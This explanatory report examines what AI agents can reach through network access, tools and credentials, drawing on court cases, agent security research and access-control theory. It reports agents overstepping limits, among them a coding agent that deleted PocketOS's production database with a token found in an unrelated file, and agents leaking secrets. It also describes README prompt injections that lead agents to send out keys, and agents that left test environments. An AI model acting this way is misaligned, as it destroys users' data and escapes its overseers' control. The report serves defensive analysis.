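Sites often detect bots without showing a puzzle. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, checks the visitor's network address, what the browser reports about itself, and the timing of clicks and requests. It then serves the page, slows the visitor down, shows a puzzle or refuses access. A browser in a data centre looks less like an ordinary visitor than one on a home laptop, so a site might refuse an agent running in the cloud but admit the same agent running on its user's own machine. It's hard to know what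 share of agents these systems stop, because a site can't count the ones it fails to recognise.

### Amazon against Comet and Muse

Some sites block agents even when the user has an account and has asked the agent to use it. Amazon has tried to block them through the courts and with its own software.

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released a web browser called Comet, with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith recounts that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, and repeated this afterwards. The companies disagreed mainly about the user-agent string, a line of text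 that a browser sends to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active and so let Amazon block it. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant at one point, and the companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US law against hacking) and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, which would have kept the Assistant out while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the injunction on hold and then overturned it on August 4.

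The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization, and the appeal depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. The judges decided it was the shopper, using the Assistant as a tool. The shopper's browser requests each page from Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions, but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

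Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that retailers now face "agent traffic no statute lets them bar", but the ruling is narrower. Judge Smith limited the decision to the evidence in this case and left open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant closely enough to count as accessing Amazon. In 2016, the same court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to cause messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. In the new opinion, the court distinguished that case partly because the earlier judges had assumed access without discussing it. The court's reasoning also depends on the Comet browser running on the shopper's own computer. If an AI company runs the browser in its own data centre, the company's machines do contact the shop, so the ruling might not protect the company.

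In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left it in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). In the latest reported step, Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The appeals court had noted that its decision didn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. The March injunction no longer keeps Comet out of the store, but Amazon could still win on its new claims.

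Amazon can block an agent without a court order, and on September 20 it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that an unauthorized AI agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage.

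The Muse case shows that agents can't reach every system a person can. The customer has an account and could place the order by hand, and the agent can operate the page, but Amazon turns the agent away. Amazon blocked Muse even though it says the agent doesn't identify itself. Amazon may still miss other agents, or stop recognising this one.

Google's upcoming rule for its office suite will allow agents in only through its official tools. Under a rule like that, an agent's permission to enter can depend on having an official integration. If many large services adopted and enforced similar rules, the number of integrations would be a better guide to what agents can reach.

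### How agents can identify themselves

A site has to tell agents apart to admit some and refuse others. Anyone can copy another program's user-agent string, and network addresses are hard to interpret because many companies rent machines from the same cloud provider. A draft standard called Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures instead. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September version for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

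The operator of an agent creates a pair of keys, publishes one at a web address and keeps the other private. When the agent sends a request, it uses the private key to sign a few details, including the name of the site and an expiry time. It sends the signature and the public key's address with the request. The site fetches that key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the matching private key signed the details. The site can then log, limit, admit or block requests that give that address, and recognise the same agent next time. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, because someone who intercepts one may be able to reuse it until then.

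A valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether the user authorized the purchase. Meunier and Major leave those judgments to the site. The draft is for honest operators that want sites to recognise them. Signing is optional, so an unwelcome agent can leave its requests unsigned, and its operator can also abandon one address and set up another.

Google is among the companies trying Web Bot Auth, and it describes its version as experimental in *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Its *Changelog* records a new user-agent name, Google-Agent, in March 2026 and instructions for checking signatures in May. According to Search Engine Land, Google is testing the protocol with some agents that run on its own infrastructure and doesn't yet sign every request they make. A site that rejected every unsigned request would therefore turn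 away some requests from Google's real agents. Google advises sites to keep checking network addresses and user-agent strings as well.

Site owners have an older way to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, a file called robots.txt. According to the blog No Hacks, Google-Agent will typically ignore the file because Google treats visits started by a person like browser visits. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about Comet, treating the shopper as the visitor. If that view prevails, robots.txt will do little to keep out agents that act for a particular user.

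It isn't clear whether signatures will increase or reduce what agents can reach. A site that blocks all unfamiliar bots could start admitting the ones it can verify. But an agent that signs its requests is also easier to block, so a company has little reason to have its agent sign requests when it expects the site to refuse them.

### Networks and sandboxes

A company's internal expenses form may accept connections only from machines on the company network. An agent on an employee's laptop can usually open the form if the laptop is on that network, but an agent in the cloud can't unless the company gives it a connection. Some factory equipment isn't connected to any outside network, so somebody has to operate it on site. A better model wouldn't help in these cases, because its requests still couldn't reach the system. The same limits apply to a person working from home without a connection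 to the office.

Administrators can also restrict the traffic that leaves an agent's machine, using a sandbox that blocks all of it or allows only approved addresses. This matters most when the agent follows instructions that it shouldn't. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted harmful instructions in README files, which an agent may read when it installs a project. A commercial agent with access to a terminal, files and the network sent private data to an outside party in up to 85% of tests. None of the 15 participants in a user study detected the planted instructions. The researchers also tried 18 automated defences, and neither the rule-based ones nor those that used language models detected the instructions reliably without too many false alarms.

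If the same agent ran in a sandbox that blocked all outgoing traffic, it would be as easy to fool and might still attempt the transfer, but the sandbox would keep the data from leaving. The same block would also stop an agent from downloading a program or opening a pull request, so administrators usually have to allow some traffic, and each address they allow adds to what the agent can affect.

A sandbox keeps an agent out of other systems only if it works as its operator believes. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments and entered other systems.

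### Approval rules and refusals

A harness can refuse to run certain commands or require the user's approval first. It might let an agent read any file in a project, require approval before the agent pushes changes to GitHub, and never allow it to delete a branch. Approval works well if the user reads and understands the request. But someone who sees forty prompts in an afternoon may start approving them without reading, and Zechner's shortcut for launching Claude Code switches the prompts off.

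Rules that the software enforces are more dependable than rules that the model only reads. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the kernel, the part of an operating system that decides what each program may touch. They examined four open-source assistants of a type that OpenClaw made popular, which people run on their own machines and connect to their files, email and other accounts. These assistants keep some of their safety guidance in text files that the model reads, but this guidance can only influence the model, because later text may lead the model to disregard it. Similarly, in the GitHub experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues, telling the agent which interface to use had little effect, and removing the shell's login had more.

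Software enforcement can also be badly built. All four assistants controlled file access at the same privilege level at which they processed incoming text, so if that part of the program failed, no separate layer would restrict access. Several protections failed even when Pirch and colleagues assumed an attacker with modest abilities. One of the four, Nvidia's NemoClaw, runs an existing agent inside a more secure runtime meant to enforce limits that the agent lacks. The researchers think established operating-system security methods could fix many of the weaknesses, but that some things these agents do are insecure by design.

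Companies also train models to refuse some requests, such as breaking into a stranger's account. Whether a model refuses depends more on what the request looks like than on which system it involves. A model may search a mailbox for someone who claims to own it, though it can't check the claim. It may also refuse a security tester who has permission. Refusals stop some misuse, but they vary between models, so a request that one model declines may succeed with another. They are less useful against instructions that look like part of the job. In a simulation by Kao and colleagues, models from all four families tested tended to follow planted instructions that resembled ordinary steps for setting up software.

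### Physical presence and legal identity

The agents in OSWorld 2.0 could work on a visa application, but they couldn't give fingerprints at a consulate. An agent can order a replacement disk for a server and update the inventory, but a person or a robot has to install the disk. An agent with a budget can sometimes hire someone for the physical part, but then what it can get done depends on whether that person accepts the job.

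Legal identity is a separate obstacle that would remain even if the whole process took place online. A bank has to know which person or company will own an account. Judge Smith described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" when discussing the hacking law, but an agent can't be a bank's customer either. It can fill in the forms for a customer, who then has to pass the identity check. Even a more capable model would need a customer unless the law or the bank's rules changed.

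### Where agents reach further than people

Comparing agents with people can also understate what agents can reach. Many employees have permission to do things that they don't know how to do. A clerk's account might allow a full export of supplier records through an API, but the clerk will probably never find the option because it isn't in any of the program's menus. An agent with the clerk's login could read the documentation, write a small client and request the export. A company that had relied on nobody finding the export would need to restrict the account's permissions.

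A good programmer could always have done this, but agents let ordinary users do some of it too, and do it quickly. With Cloudflare's two-tool server, for example, an agent can find the few endpoints it needs without knowing the API. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, agents sometimes extracted hidden data from applications, which few office workers would know how to do.

Agents can also work at a scale that one person can't. Fifty copies of an agent could each check a different supplier's website at once, if the user can pay for them and the sites don't limit the traffic. The assistants that Pirch and colleagues studied can start work on a schedule, so they may act while their owner is asleep. They can also install "skills" that other people have published, some of which include new programs. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills, but the security service VirusTotal had documented hundreds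 of malicious ones by February 2026, so an agent that installs skills may give a stranger access to its owner's accounts.

### A narrower claim

General tools don't let an agent reach every system that a person can. But on a machine where someone has already signed in, an agent can probably operate most of the software that person could use there, as long as the session lasts and no check requires the person's body or legal identity. The site or the harness may still block the agent, the model may refuse the task, and the agent may make mistakes on long jobs.

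Counting integrations is an unreliable way to estimate what an agent can reach. An agent may be able to use an old stock program that is open on its screen without an integration, but it still needs a login and network access to use a service that has one. The count matters more where a service admits agents only through its official tools, as Google plans to require.

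## How do credentials decide what an agent can affect?

Most users start an agent on their own computer, where it inherits the logins already there. On an ordinary operating system, a program can open nearly any file that the person who started it can open. If a developer asks a coding agent to fix a typo on a web page, the agent's shell can usually also read the developer's tax return, the GitHub login stored by `gh` and a key to the company's cloud account. Security engineers call this ambient authority, which is permission a program has because of where it runs, whether or not its task needs it.

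Developers often keep keys in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally copies to every program it starts. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists this copying among the weaknesses of coding harnesses. A command the agent runs may receive Amazon cloud keys or an OpenAI key because the harness didn't remove them.

### The confused deputy

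Programs with more authority than a job needs caused problems long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the engineers let it write to any file there. The same folder held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that folder, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

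Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user and some from its place in the system folder, and it had no way to specify which to use for a given file. The engineers couldn't make the compiler reject every file in the system folder, because some users might have good reason to write there, and blocking only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to change the bills wouldn't have a capability for the billing file.

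An agent that holds its user's credentials and reads text from strangers is in much the same position as the compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The finance agent's payment tool has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can check who is calling, but it can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

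Agents are harder to repair than the compiler was. Hardy could trace the loss to one rule about one folder, while a model might ignore a hostile message nine times and follow it the tenth. Capabilities would protect a user who only wants a summary, because the agent would need access only to the inbox. They would offer less protection if the user wants the agent to read and pay invoices, since it would then need access to both the inbox and payments.

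An agent may have permissions that its user lacks. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks a company's agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent answers, it uses its own permissions to show the employee restricted data. A company can prevent this by having the agent use a token that carries only the employee's permissions.

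### Scope and lifetime

A token can also have a limited lifetime, after which it stops working. Suppose an agent must upload one photograph to a shop's website. The owner could give it a token that controls the whole hosting account and never expires, or one that can only write to the `photos` folder and expires after 15 minutes. Either would allow the upload. If the agent accidentally copies the token into a log and a stranger finds it a month later, the first token would let the stranger delete the customer database, while the second would have expired. But a short lifetime does little to protect against the agent's own mistakes, because the agent could overwrite every photograph in the folder within the first minute.

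*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends basing an agent's permissions on its task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test can't also change the system that releases the software. A separate service would issue a short-lived credential for each operation. This is difficult because a person or program has to work out what the task needs before the agent starts, and a coding agent often finds that out while working.

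### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. On April 24, 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, an agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, published a statement, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

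The agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway gave no warning that it could do more.

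The agent then used `curl` to send one request naming the `volumeDelete` operation and the volume's identifier. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have left 48 hours to undo it, but Railway's API had no such delay at the time and didn't ask for confirmation.

Accounts differ on what the agent found. Tom Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that it found a key for Amazon's cloud and then looked for the backups. Crane and Abdelwahab's version is much more credible because they were on opposite sides of the dispute and both describe a Railway API token and the same single request. Abdelwahab adds that the token was long-lived and had account-wide scope, the broadest that Railway offers.

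Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have had a narrower token. Crane says that every Railway token has full power and that customers had wanted scoped ones for years. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and a separate sign-in method for outside apps. Project tokens, on this account, can also be limited to one environment. Abdelwahab says the right scope existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A writer for The Daily WTF tried that process for *Empty Pockets* and made a project token, but got no option to narrow it further.

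These accounts may be compatible. Railway's three kinds of token limit where the holder can act, but apparently not which operations the holder can perform there. A project token would have protected Crane's other projects. But if the live domains and the production volume were in the same project, a token that could change the domains could also have deleted the volume.

Crane first believed that the backups were gone too, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups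 at another site. On April 27, Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API.

The agent's reason for the deletion is less certain. When Crane asked, it produced a "confession" saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had broken a rule against destructive commands. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour without accurate information about the cause, so the deletion request is better evidence.

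### What a count would have shown

A public count of integrations would have included Railway, which had promoted its MCP server the day before the deletion, but the count would have been the same whether or not Crane's token was on the machine. A list of PocketOS's own integrations would also have missed the danger, because the agent reached Railway with `curl`. An inventory of the credentials the agent could read would have revealed the danger, but only if its author had checked what the token allowed, because Crane thought it was for domains.

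Abdelwahab recommends the MCP server as a safer option. Users choose which projects it covers, its tokens are short-lived, and it has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because installing the server would not have removed the old token from its file, and an agent with a shell could still have used it. In the GitHub experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues, agents relied more on the integration once the shell's login was gone.

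### Three other ways to go wrong

Smith's article describes another credential that allowed more than the task required. Somebody asked an agent to create a sample database for testing. The agent found an SSH key, which gives access to a remote computer, and used it to copy real data, including personal information, into a database that the whole team could see. The chief executive of AppViewX, which sells controls for such credentials, told the story without naming the company where it happened.

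A narrower scope might not have helped in a case from July 28, 2026, where the agent mistook a live database for a disposable one. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to a personal website's production database and let it repair the database's structure, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The agent ran a command from Prisma, a database management program, that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs the address of a "shadow" database for scratch work, and the agent supplied the production address. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026).

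The command emptied or removed all 22 tables, including those holding users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools, as Antipov (2026) recounts in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. All these accounts come from the developer's own posts. The job arguably required permission to change tables, so the missing precaution was a separate test database with a login that worked only there.

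An agent can also do harm by reading. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant on a routine code review couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. The paper reports similar behavior across ten sessions. The assistant reportedly admitted the leak, but its admission is no more reliable than the PocketOS confession. *SNARE* (2026) provides better evidence that agents expose credentials. It gave four combinations of agent and model a harmless data-migration task, and all four copied production credentials from a settings file into files they created, when they could have referred to the credentials by name. Anyone who could open the new files could then have read the credentials.

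These cases show what can happen, but not how often. The security company Cyera advertises a collection of 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of sessions in which agents had similar access and did no damage. The collection is more useful as a list of incidents to investigate.

### Harm without a software flaw

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, a May 2026 analysis by Hardik Goel of Microsoft, examines agents that run in the cloud with powerful permissions. One of its scenarios combines ambient authority with the confused deputy problem. A coding agent runs in a container, an isolated space on a server, with network access, API keys in its environment variables, and a shell, which it needs to search code and run tests. An attacker puts instructions in a project's README that recommend certain commands as part of analyzing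 the project. The agent runs the commands, which inherit the API keys and send them to the attacker's server in an ordinary web request.

Every program in this scenario works as designed. The shell runs the command it receives, the operating system passes on the variables, and the network delivers the request. A software update therefore wouldn't fix the problem, but removing the keys or blocking the connection would.

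An agent can sometimes affect systems outside its own container. In Goel's second scenario, the agent has few permissions itself but can start an automated workflow that tests and releases software. The workflow runs elsewhere with production credentials. If the agent can also edit the workflow's scripts, it can indirectly do whatever those credentials allow.

Goel also ran a small experiment with GPT-5.1 and five tools, including a shell and a way to send web requests. The experiment tested each of four risks in ten runs without a defence and ten with one. A run counted as unsafe if the agent did something beyond its task, such as reading a secret.

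| Risk | Defence | Unsafe runs without defence | Unsafe runs with defence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Using the shell when file tools would do | Allow only the necessary tools | 40% | 0% |
| Following instructions planted in a project | Filter the content | 90% | 50% |
| Reading secrets from environment variables | Remove the secrets | 100% | 0% |
| Running a script that sends secrets out | Check scripts against a policy | 100% | 0% |

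Removing the secrets was almost certain to work, because an agent can't leak a key it doesn't have. The more useful result is that the agent completed its task in all ten runs without them, so it had never needed them. The content filter was the weakest defence, and with so few runs, the drop from nine unsafe runs to five could be chance. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration, with one model and invented tasks. Many real jobs need some credentials, so an agent couldn't do them if all its credentials were deleted.

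### Judgement, backups and reach

A sceptic could say that the PocketOS deletion had little to do with reach, because a careful engineer with the same token would have asked before deleting anything, and a recent backup held elsewhere would have limited the damage to a morning's disruption. Madden instead calls such losses "tool failures", because database programs have long relied on users to avoid destructive commands. Madden works for Prisma and was announcing a version without the shadow database, but the criticism also applies to Railway's old API.

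Agents sometimes take steps that their users never approved, and better judgement would prevent many of them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it. An agent can cause damage even while completing its task correctly. We can't predict how often this happens from an agent's reach alone, and two agents with the same credentials may differ greatly in how safe they are to use.

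An agent's reach determines the largest loss it can cause, and its behaviour determines how likely that loss is. Suppose an agent wrongly tries to delete a production volume in one session out of 10,000, and a company runs 50,000 sessions a year. If the agent has an account-wide token, the company should expect about five deletions a year. A model that makes the mistake a tenth as often would reduce that to one every two years. If the token can only edit domains, every attempt would fail, whichever model the company used. A one-in-10,000 mistake is also very hard to measure before it happens, but a company can find out what a token permits by reading the provider's documentation or testing it on a spare account.

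Backups can make a loss less permanent, but a backup that the agent's token can delete offers little protection from that agent. Railway restored PocketOS's data, so the request evidently had not destroyed every copy, though Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used. A backup can't undo some other losses, such as a leaked password or a payment to a stranger.

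## How could one agent's reach be calculated from its environment and credentials?

Finding out what a single token permits is fairly easy. Calculating an agent's whole reach means doing this for every credential the agent has or could find, and also checking which systems it can connect to and what requests its tools can send.

### A definition

An agent's possible reach is the set of pairs (resource, operation) that meet three conditions:

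1. The agent can connect to the resource.
2. At least one of its tools can send the operation to the resource.
3. The agent holds, or can obtain, a credential that allows the operation.

A resource might be a database, a mailbox or a calendar, and an operation might be reading, changing or deleting it. The calendar agent with a view-only token has (calendar, read) in its reach but not (calendar, change). Public web pages need no credential, so they meet the third condition automatically.

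Goel describes an agent as a combination of a model, tools, an execution environment and privileges. The three conditions above depend on all of these except the model. Two agents with the same tools, environment and credentials therefore have the same possible reach, even if one runs on a much weaker model.

Working out what an agent "can obtain" takes the most effort, because one credential may open a place that contains another. The procedure is:

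1. List the credentials the agent starts with, including any it can read on its own machine.
2. Find every pair that those credentials allow, given the agent's tools and network connections.
3. Look for credentials that the agent could read or create with those operations, and add them to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.

Mathematicians call the final list a closure. Let C₀ be the starting credentials and F(C) the credentials an agent could get by using those in C. Then C₁ = C₀ ∪ F(C₀), C₂ = C₁ ∪ F(C₁), and so on until two sets in a row are the same. The procedure never removes anything from the list, so it must stop if the number of credentials is finite.

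Each round may also add tools and connections. An agent with a shell can install new programs, and a login to a remote computer may let it connect to machines that its own computer can't reach. Sometimes an agent can use a credential that it can't read. In Goel's release-workflow scenario, the agent edits scripts that run elsewhere with production logins. The calculation should treat those logins as obtained, because the agent can decide what the scripts do with them.

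### Two invented agents

In this invented example, agent A has no shell but has 40 integrations, each of which lets it read one service. Agent B has no integrations, but it has a shell, an open network connection and a token that lets it read and change 30 code repositories. One repository contains a file with a key that lets anyone who has it read and change 12 databases. To keep the numbers small, the example considers only reading and changing, and leaves out public websites and the agents' own machines.

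Agent A's reach is 40 pairs, all of them for reading. If it found a password in a message, its reach would stay the same, because none of its tools could send the password anywhere.

Agent B's token lets it read and change 30 repositories, which gives it 60 pairs in the first round. It can obtain the database key by reading those repositories, and the key adds 24 pairs in the second round. If the databases contain no more credentials, the third round adds nothing, and Agent B has 84 pairs in total, 42 of them for changing something.

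The table shows how many systems Agent B could change after various alterations to its set-up, each made separately.

| Alteration to Agent B's set-up | Repositories | Databases | Total it can change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Block all network traffic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block all traffic except to the repositories | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Limit the token to one repository without the key | 1 | 0 | 1 |
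| Limit the token to the repository with the key | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Make the token read-only for all 30 repositories | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Cancel the database key | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The integration count is 40 for Agent A and 0 for Agent B in every row, so A always ranks first, although A can't change anything and B can change something in every row but one. The original agents can read almost the same number of systems, 40 for A and 42 for B.

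The read-only token is the easiest row to get wrong. Agent B can still change all 12 databases with it, because it only needed to read the repository to get the key. Deleting the file with the key might not remove this access, since repositories usually keep old versions of their files, so somebody has to revoke the key at the databases.

### Can an algorithm always find the answer?

Computer scientists began studying this problem when many people had to share one computer. Their theory applies to agents because an agent's tools work much like system calls, which a program uses to ask the operating system to act for it. Pirch and colleagues make this comparison in their study of agent security.

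Lampson's *Protection* (1971) described permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a "domain", such as a user or program, and each column is an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists what the domain may do to the object. Agent B's row would have "read" and "write" under each of the 30 repositories and nothing under the databases, so it would contain only 60 of B's 84 pairs.

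Under the matrix's rules, a domain can pass on a right if it owns the object or if the right has a "copy flag". Lampson included the flag so that people could run an untested program without letting it give away their access. Most API tokens have no equivalent protection, because any program that reads the token can usually use it. A developer who stores a token in a repository in effect gives the token's permissions to everyone who can read that repository.

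Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could predict where a right might end up. In their model, a command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out simple steps that can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject (a user or program) or an object. For example, one command lets a file's owner give someone else permission to read it. A right "leaks" if some sequence of commands would put it in a cell of the access matrix that didn't have it before. Ordinary file sharing counts as a leak, so the researchers suggested removing trusted users from the matrix before checking for leaks.

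They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. They did this by building a set of permissions that imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each position on the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one, which keeps the positions in order. The symbol at a position becomes a right that the subject has over itself. Another right records the machine's current state and its position on the tape. Each step of the machine becomes a command that checks and replaces these rights, and creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape.

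In this construction, a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict, for every possible machine, whether it will reach that state. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could predict this too, so it can't exist.

The proof relies on commands that create new subjects. Without create commands, an algorithm can always find the answer, but Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is complete for polynomial space, so large cases could take an impractically long time. An algorithm can also always find the answer if each command performs only one step, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in a proof about these one-step systems, but the main theorem still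 holds.

The theorem rules out a single method of checking safety that works for all systems. As Harrison and colleagues pointed out, it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe.

### A version with a quick answer

*A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) presents a fast method for a more restricted system, the take-grant model. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* explains the model's rules. The model is a graph in which points represent users, programs and files, and labelled arrows show what rights each has over the others. A user with the "take" right over something can acquire any right that it has. A user with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the user has. Users can also create new things and remove their own rights.

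In this model, Agent B can "take" from the repository, which holds a key that permits changes to the databases. Applying the take rule once gives B the right to change them.

To find out whether somebody could ever obtain a certain right, the algorithm looks for somebody who already has it, then checks whether a suitable chain of take and grant arrows connects the two. It doesn't have to try every sequence of rules, and its running time is proportional to the size of the graph, even though users can create any number of new objects.

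In *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System* (1996), Frank and Bishop calculate the whole closure by applying the rules until nothing new appears. In the worst case, the time grows with the fourth power of the number of points in the graph, so doubling the points could multiply the time by 16. That could be slow for a large company but would be easy for one agent with a few hundred resources.

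The basic take-grant result assumes that everyone who could help transfer a right will do so. Bishop gives separate conditions for "theft", in which nobody who has the right gives it away. Assuming full cooperation is probably too pessimistic about human colleagues, who may refuse a strange request. It may be more realistic for other agents, like the finance agent in the earlier example, which paid a stranger's invoice.

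An agent can also get information without permission to read the original. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, distinguish between gaining authority to read something and receiving its contents, usually as a copy and with somebody's help. Suppose a nightly program copies the company's payroll into one of Agent B's repositories. B can then read everyone's salary, although the pair (payroll database, read) isn't part of its reach. A company worried about leaks would have to trace copies of its data as well as permissions.

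The 1976 theorem isn't much of an obstacle for an agent like B, because the calculation uses a fixed list of credentials and resources and so always ends. The calculation gets harder if the agent can change the permission system itself, for example with an administrator's login that can create accounts and give them new rights. One could then assume that the agent already has every right it could give to itself or to an account it creates. This may overstate its reach, but it avoids predicting every sequence of changes.

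### How companies map paths between accounts

Security teams already do similar calculations to find out how far an intruder could get. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) studied an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. They built a graph with an arrow wherever control of one thing gives control of another. An intruder who controls a machine can act as anyone logged in to it, and can then control any other machine those people administer. The intruder's reach is everything that can be reached by following the arrows from the first machine.

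Starting from almost any machine, an intruder could take over many others. Heat-ray looked for small sets of arrows whose removal would cut off as much as possible. An administrator accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the program used those decisions to improve its later suggestions. With a few hours of an administrator's time, it found changes that would reduce by 96% the number of machines from which an intruder could reach a large part of the organisation.

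Many unnecessary arrows came from ordinary decisions, such as leaving someone's old permissions in place after they changed jobs. Each decision might look reasonable by itself, so someone reviewing permissions one at a time could easily approve them all. With agents, too, a token for 30 repositories and a key in a settings file may each seem acceptable to the person responsible for it, who may not know about the other.

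SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) distinguishes an access graph, which shows who has access to what, from an attack graph, which shows what that access leads to. For Agent B, the access graph would contain the 30 repositories, and the attack graph would also include the 12 databases. SpecterOps sells BloodHound, software that maps these paths, so it has an interest in presenting them as important, but its examples are informative. At some organisations, every ordinary user had administrator rights on every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody noticed because the users never used those rights. An agent trying to get around an obstacle might be more likely than an ordinary user to discover them.

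This kind of mapping has begun to include AI agents. Help Net Security's *SpecterOps brings AWS attack path management and AI to hybrid identity security* (2026) reports that BloodHound Enterprise now covers Amazon's cloud and Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities, in the same graph as GitHub, Okta and other services. According to SecurityBrief UK, SpecterOps says security teams can use the graph to examine how identities with delegated permissions could create indirect routes to privileged access. An agent that uses its owner's login might be harder to find, because the graph may show only the owner.

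### Weighing the pairs

A simple count gives the same weight to permission to edit a lunch menu as to permission to edit the payroll. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) faced a similar problem when they measured a program's attack surface, the set of ways an attacker could use it to cause damage. In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, they call it "misleading" to count these ways as if they were all equal.

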